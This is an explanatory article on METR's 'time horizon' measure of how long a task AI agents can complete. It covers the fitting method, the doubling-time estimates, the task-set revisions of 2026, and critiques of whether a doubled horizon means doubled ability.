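| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

METR finds the horizon and the slope by computer, choosing the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount, but Nguyen and Fithian found this to be wrong for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

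METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. A success rate of 80 percent means log-odds of 1.39. In the example, reaching it requires halving the two-hour task length 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 times, which gives 120 / 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50 percent success and about 24 minutes at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80 percent horizons about a fifth as long as the 50 percent ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

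The growth rate hardly depends on whether the horizon is measured at 50 or 80 percent success. If all models have the same slope, the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both double in the same time. In the original data, the doubling time was 213 days for the 80 percent horizon and 212 days for the 50 percent horizon.

Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99 percent. In the example, the 99 percent horizon is 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

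### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it. When models finish a task, they are usually several times faster than people. They often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and they need to look up fewer things.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

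A time horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to replace people who work eight hours a day. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge, and results that can't be graded automatically. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

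To estimate how much tidier their tasks were than real work, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The tasks averaged 3.2 features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones, but the study had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper.

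### The first result

To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The 95 percent interval runs from 171 to 249 days.

METR calculated the interval by drawing 10,000 new samples from the task families, tasks and runs and repeating the whole analysis on each. The same method gives much wider intervals for single models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original horizon as 56 minutes, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes.

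The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model because most measurement errors affect all the models in a similar way. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for their length, it would overestimate every model's time horizon, but the slope of the trend would barely change.

Errors in estimated task times distort the measured growth rate more when they affect short and long tasks differently. As a check, METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose reviewers had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer slightly familiar with the code. The horizon on that test doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. METR's contractors took much longer on the easiest problems than the reviewers had estimated. These low estimates made weaker models' horizons too short, so growth looked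 too fast.

The study also found that repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it.

### A larger set of tasks, and its limit

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

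The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | New 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

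Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. Its doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the set of tasks changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old horizons for models from before 2023.

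Anyone who quotes a single horizon should therefore say which version it comes from. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes on January 3, and the estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes by the end of the month. For o3, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of the original study, gives about 110 minutes, which is between the two figures in the table. METR got 78 minutes when it ran o3 on the old tasks with its new testing software.

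More seriously, models were approaching the top of the scale. With the slope of 0.6 from the example, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 92 percent of one-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 95 percent. That difference is too small to measure well, so only long tasks can distinguish the two models. On eight-hour tasks, their success rates are 65 and 77 percent. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, the stronger model would solve about four more of them, so a doubling of the horizon would depend on the results of four tasks, most of them with estimated lengths.

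METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than two years of progress at the original rate. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded from it that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

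In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The results bear on how much AI could speed up AI research. In the rest of the post's title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

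The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from January, or almost three doublings, although the two figures come from different tasks.

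Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. His article and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both state that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the rate METR later measured for models since 2023.

Timing people on tasks this long takes a great many hours. Five people would need a combined 200 hours to each complete the same 40-hour task, even if they all succeeded. A dozen such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study. Newsroom America describes the length of the added tasks as estimated, so the longest horizons probably still depend on judgments about how long people would take.

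METR also tested models on work that requires judgment and that a computer cannot grade. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The newest models have improved at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had graded the models' performance as "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can meet METR's standard for the exercise even if its staff wouldn't use it.

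These grades are only ordinal, so the improvement has no doubling time. The 3.6-month doubling time applies only to tasks with a human completion time and a clear pass-or-fail result.

Part of the gap may exist because developers rely on reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

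## Whether a doubled time horizon means doubled ability

A time horizon can literally double, because time has a true zero. Whether a model with a doubled horizon is also twice as able depends on how task length relates to difficulty. The same test results show exponential growth when measured in hours of human work and roughly steady growth when measured in scores, and they are not enough to determine which measure reflects the growth in ability.

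### The case for the measure

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob distrusts most charts of benchmark scores but lists METR's horizons among the few "natural" metrics, which directly estimate a real-world quantity. (Vaintrob discloses a friendship with one of the METR study's lead authors.) Measuring ability in hours also links it to money, because employers often pay by the hour. A model that completes a two-hour job has replaced twice as much paid work as one that completes a one-hour job.

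The exponential trend is also a real finding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the horizons without using the models' release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to double at regular intervals. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential.

METR's David Rein also argued on the AXRP podcast that benchmark designers usually make tests harder by requiring rarer expertise. Models came to solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they still failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein thinks that timing people who already have the expertise removes it as a factor in a task's difficulty and comes closer to measuring agency, or very roughly the number of actions the task requires.

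The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, although the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave that kind of difficulty out. A model could therefore become far more expert without a longer horizon, so even METR's intended reading covers only part of what people mean by ability.

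### Steady scores, exponential hours

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed against its release date. The chart looks much like METR's own chart of time horizons on a logarithmic axis. Each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. A model that completes 70 percent of the tasks has about ten times the horizon of one that completes 50 percent, since 20 points are about 3.3 doublings. But few people would call a programmer who scored 70 on a test ten times as good as one who scored 50.

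This happens because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, with roughly similar numbers at each doubling of length. Every time the models master the next doubling, the score rises by about the same amount. The exponential growth in horizons then comes from the wide range of human times, and Lewis suggests an explanation for that range:

time taken = constant × 10^(difficulty − ability of the person)

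Suppose four tasks have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a person needs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes to do them. If a model gains one unit of ability each year, it masters one more task and its time horizon grows tenfold. Its ability rises linearly, but its horizon grows exponentially because the person takes ten times as long on each harder task.

Lewis supports this with research on how long people take to answer questions. The logarithms of these times usually follow a bell curve, and a difference in ability multiplies the times by a constant factor. The times METR recorded when several people did the same task varied in a similar way. This evidence makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it, because the formula needs a unit of difficulty, and no one has a unit that is independent of time or test scores.

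If the formula is right, the same task could count as one, two or four hours long, depending on the ability of the people METR hired to do it. Like other errors in the human times, this would leave the doubling time about the same.

### The latest step and all the earlier ones

Lewis also considers what would follow if ability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, before it corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026.) The step between the two versions would then have added 426 minutes of ability, more than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. The same step is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 percentage points in raw score.

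The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and on the 80 percent horizon the step to it was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. However, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress, on both horizons and with smaller errors. Changing the unit or moving the zero point does not change the relative sizes of the steps.

A defender can answer that every steady exponential has this property. Under Moore's law, each doubling adds as many components to a chip as the previous chip had in total, and nobody considers that absurd. But Moore's law is a claim only about components. The comparison is a defense of the claim that task length doubles, whereas Lewis objects to the further step from length to ability.

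Another possible defense is that we intuitively underestimate large differences in ability, much as we perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with either view, but points out that a child who progresses from multiplication tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then have become many thousands of times better at mathematics. An AI could also be a thousand times better than the average expert and still be nowhere near the best.

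One reader of Lewis's essay argued that the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index express the same thing in different units, since steady progress on a logarithmic scale is exponential progress on the underlying scale. This is probably right, and it explains why the two charts can look so different for the same models. The steepness of either chart therefore isn't evidence of how fast ability is growing, because it depends on the choice of unit.

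### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Lewis found a strange side effect of METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. If the records are changed so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it had failed, its 50 percent horizon falls by about a quarter. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limits, METR says that doing better on very hard tasks can similarly lower a model's 80 percent horizon. It recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

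Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating the time a person needs to difficulty for AI with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and allowed it only to rise. All the models share one spline. It is close to a straight line for tasks under 2 minutes and over 30 minutes but nearly flat in between, so a 30-minute task is on average barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one.

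Equal multiples of the time horizon are therefore not equal gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the first was much easier.

To test whether the spline was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of the spline were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same answer. The flat stretch therefore casts more doubt on the size of the gains in the middle of the chart than on the size of the recent gains.

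### Two tests of what a horizon means

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Nguyen and Fithian test it in two ways, but they set aside whether METR's tasks represent real work and whether its human completion times are accurate.

Their test of predictiveness asks whether human time predicts success. An invented example shows what can go wrong on a flat stretch.

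| | Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 15-minute tasks | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 46% | 4 minutes |
| Model B | 54% | 50% | 15 minutes |

Model B's horizon is nearly four times as long as Model A's, but Model B succeeds only 4 percentage points more often at either task length, so calling this a near-quadrupling of ability would be misleading. Across METR's whole set of tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well. It predicts difficulty weakly only for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

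Comparability requires that the same multiple mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. METR's tasks don't meet this requirement because of the flat stretch, and tasks longer than the current ones could have flat or steep stretches of their own. The method that assumes a straight line would not reveal them.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that has no unit of time. The score comes from item response theory and depends only on which tasks the model solved and how hard those tasks were for AI. When they shifted and stretched the scores to fit METR's logarithmic axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own corrected time horizons matched METR's visibly less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of the models' relative ability, but less accurate in the minutes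 and hours it assigns to them.

On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart means that the ability score rises by about equal steps, and the doubling comes from converting the score into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian call the close match a coincidence that would not have held if the spline had curved more.

Each doubling of the time horizon can also be expressed as a change in the odds of success. With the typical slope of 0.6 on METR's tasks, doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success on a task of any given length by 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the odds would double about every eight. Doubled odds are the closest measure of doubled ability in METR's data, although doubling the odds of finishing a task is not the same as doubling skill.

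### How small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon

A simple model shows how a horizon can double when a model has barely changed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human minutes. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life:

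chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why a model with an eight-hour time horizon cannot simply do two eight-hour tasks in a row to finish a sixteen-hour one.

Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. Suppose each step takes a person one minute, and the model's success at each step is independent of the others. The horizon in minutes is then the number of steps at which the chance of completing them all falls to 50 percent, or ln(0.5) / ln(chance of success per step).

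| Success per step | 50 percent horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 minutes | 0.2% |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 5% |
| 99% | 69 minutes | 55% |
| 99.5% | 138 minutes | 74% |
| 99.9% | 11.5 hours | 94% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the horizon because it doubles the average number of steps between failures, although the model gets only one more step in 200 right. A user who checks every step would hardly notice the change, but it helps someone who wants to leave the model alone for two hours a great deal.

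The formula also predicts how much shorter the horizon gets when a job requires more reliability. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

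Ord compared the formula with METR's data by eye and found that it fitted about as well as METR's curve. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would mean a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20 percent.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In new fits with an added parameter, k, its value was below 1 for every model, meaning that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The typical value was about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people. The table compares the two formulas with METR's curve for a model with a two-hour horizon.

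| | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 30-minute task | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Longest task with 99 percent success | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |

The last two columns are nearly the same except in the bottom row, where they differ by a factor of about six. Ord gives a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data, and says it is impossible to tell from the data which is right. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to the length of task a model can do almost without fail.

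The fall in the failure rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance of completing each hour of a hard one. Its overall success rate is 70 percent on one-hour tasks and 36 percent on four-hour tasks. If it failed at a constant 30 percent per hour on all tasks, its success rate on four-hour tasks would be 24 percent. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall overall because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy kind.

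Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of the kind METR fits cannot rule this out. If the curve's slope is shallow enough, as in the example above, it is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Tasks of the same length seem to differ a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. The expected figure would be about 60 percent if only length mattered and the runs were independent.

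Repeated runs can help separate the explanations, and Zhao cites an anonymous analysis of METR's data that used them and found failure rates rising within tasks. But this works only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this condition in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task in which each step could be checked. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. Multiplying one fixed success rate per step, as in the worked example, is therefore a useful illustration but a poor way to calculate a real model's reliability.

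### Other kinds of work

If the horizon measured general ability, it should be similar across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores. Few of these had good data on how long the tasks take humans. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original horizon study, timed himself on 28 questions. The results are from mid-2025, so the horizon lengths are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

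| Field | 50 percent horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | None that means anything | None |

Part of the gap in computer use came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in more than three-quarters of the failures that one benchmark's designers examined. At the other extreme, chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years. The doubling time for Tesla's self-driving is close to that of Moore's law, although METR thinks Tesla was probably far behind its competitor Waymo.

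METR also checked whether a time horizon made sense for each benchmark by measuring how fast success falls as tasks get longer. It left a benchmark out of the main results if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The factor is about 1.8 on METR's own tasks.

Length is a poor measure of difficulty for video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly reflects how little length matters. METR used video length as a stand-in for human time, though a person who can skip through a video may need far less. But the result was similar when METR counted only the parts needed for the answer. On 3,000 questions, doubling the length of those parts lowered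 GPT-4o mini's score by 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. The number of steps needed to answer a question does not seem to grow with the length of the video.

On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 completed it successfully. This weakens the argument from hourly pay, since the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. Nguyen and Fithian add that Mertens and colleagues later found that human completion time only weakly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

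### METR's own list of limits

Kwa described the limits of time horizons for METR in January 2026 because he thought readers were overstating the measure's precision and drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was just under five hours, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half, and he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent ahead.

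METR also tends to write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could favor the kinds of work where progress is fastest. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a computer can grade, so it is hard to build a computer-graded test that does not overestimate performance on real work. METR's tasks involve no interaction with other people, so it would be unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or only with regular feedback from a manager.

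Kwa still defended the horizon's long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, which he considered more important than any one model's figure. But he wrote that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation." Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. To calculate how much faster people work with a given model, METR would need to know how long those people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest of the job by hand.

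## Estimating a doubling time from a few years of data

METR trusts the growth rate of the time horizon more than any single model's horizon. It estimates that rate by fitting a line to at most 17 record-setting models. Its estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 197 days, depending on the starting year and the set of tasks. The horizon has clearly grown fast since 2019, but the faster rates quoted for the period since 2024 are much less certain.

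### Fitting the line

To find a doubling time, an analyst plots the base-2 logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line:

log2(horizon) = a + b × years

The slope, b, is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. If b is 2, the horizon doubles every six months. The fitted a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because of the logarithm, an estimate that is twice as high as it should be counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a five-hour one.

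The precision of the slope depends on how much the points scatter, how many there are and, above all, how many years they cover. Suppose the true doubling time is six months, and twelve models released at even intervals scatter around the trend line by about half a doubling. If the models cover six years, the estimated doubling time will usually fall between 5.6 and 6.5 months. If they cover only one year, it will usually fall between 4 and 11 months, because the same scatter changes the slope six times as much.

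### One chart, six doubling times

METR published its estimates for three starting years when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. The yearly multiples are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Growth per year | Newer 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
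| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates in the top row agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for the models from before 2023. In the other rows, both a later start and the newer tasks shorten the doubling time. A two-year forecast from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes gives about 70 hours at the slowest rate and about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, at the fastest.

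For models since 2023, the 95 percent interval on the original tasks runs from 129 to 211 days, so the newer estimate of 131 days is just inside it. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR notes, the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks stayed the same, and the estimate still moved almost to the bottom of that range.

A rough check of the estimates needs only two models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which were released 32.3 months apart.

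| | Original tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Growth | 54-fold | 91-fold |
| Number of doublings | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Doubling time | 5.6 months | 5.0 months |
| Doubling time from GPT-4 of November 2023 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months |

The last row starts from a later version of GPT-4, which did barely better than the first on the newer tasks. Starting less than eight months later therefore cuts the doubling time from 5.0 months to 3.8. The doubling time is also uncertain because the interval for the final model, Opus 4.5, runs from 170 to 729 minutes on the newer tasks. Replacing the estimate of 320 minutes with 170 gives a doubling time of 5.8 months from the first GPT-4, and replacing it with 729 gives 4.2 months.

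Analysts who looked at the same chart a few months apart estimated different doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By January 2026, METR's fit to both years together gave 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than either of the separate estimates. METR had added several strong models in between, and with so few data points, the choice of the first and last model can affect the estimate more than anything else.

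The 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at about the same rate, but this is not independent confirmation of that rate, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve fitted to each model's results. METR (2026) notes that two parameters are too few to estimate the horizons at different success rates separately.

### Why rates are sturdier than levels

An error that multiplies every measured horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated doubling time, but it shifts the estimated date when models reach a given horizon. If the measured horizons are all ten times too long, models reach each horizon 3.3 doublings later than estimated, or about 23 months later at seven months per doubling.

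This is largely why ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although it changed the horizons far more. METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, even if it comes from one or two people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent.

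Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope, but they have less effect when the record is long. Alex Barry examined several such errors in a March 2026 research note for METR. In one case, the software that fitted each model's success curve mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. That lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly too fast. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Lowering only Opus 4.5's horizon by 20 percent would lengthen the two-model doubling time from 5.0 to 5.2 months.

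Barry also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A version in which all models share one slope predicted unseen results best. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at about 12 hours, was the most sensitive to the choice of method, because the longest tasks are 30 hours and few results constrain the long-task end of its curve.

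Barry worried more about noise in the human times. He estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam are more likely to have been lucky. Only the strongest models have horizons long enough for this to matter much.

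To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backward to a set with no noise. On METR's usual curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. This extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. Still, the example shows how the same correction affects a long record and a short one.

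| Doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4, almost three years earlier | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| From GPT-5, six months earlier | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |

The correction lengthens the doubling time by 9 percent when the data cover almost three years. When they cover six months, it lengthens the doubling time by about 60 percent, and the apparent speedup disappears. Rates are more reliable than levels only when the record is long compared with the errors at its end.

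### Exponential growth, or something else

A doubling time assumes exponential growth. Jonas Moss tested that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using item response theory and letting ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which bends upward; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve, which levels off. All four fitted the newer METR data about equally well.

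Their forecasts differ widely. For each task length, the table gives the average predicted date at which a model would succeed half the time.

| Curve | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

With the straight line, Moss got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss acknowledges that this interval is too narrow, because it treats the human times as exact. On the other curves the doubling time changes from month to month, so no single figure describes them. Moss also fitted a fifth curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The data did little to determine that date, since the estimate hardly moved from the one Moss had assumed before fitting.

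Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of these curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upward would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a kink in the trend in about 2024.

METR did not fit an S-curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, and because it had seen no sign of growth slowing down. These are fair reasons to report a doubling time for the past, but they do not make the exponential a safer forecast, since the data would look the same at the start of an S-curve.

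Moss also argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes on a task of typical difficulty, but 0.8 minutes on a task chosen at random. Kwa and Barry answered that METR's curve already reflects this variation, because METR fits it to both hard and easy tasks of each length. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures only typical tasks. Barry's own model, also Bayesian, had given 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models.

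Barry attributed part of the disagreement to tasks that nobody had timed, because guessing their lengths makes difficulty look more scattered than it is. Even this dispute is mainly about levels rather than growth rates. If growth is exponential, switching between Moss's two definitions moves the projected date for month-long tasks at 80 percent success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

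### Three people per task

Other critics doubt the raw data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and that the original study had only about three successful attempts per task in its main collection. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer, and only one person per task could win the bonus for speed.

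Errors that lengthened every task by the same factor would not affect the doubling time, but Witkin argues that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist may do a very short task no faster than a generalist but finish a long one in a fraction of the time. If specialists were timed instead, the long tasks would be closer in length to the short ones, and the estimated doubling time would be longer.

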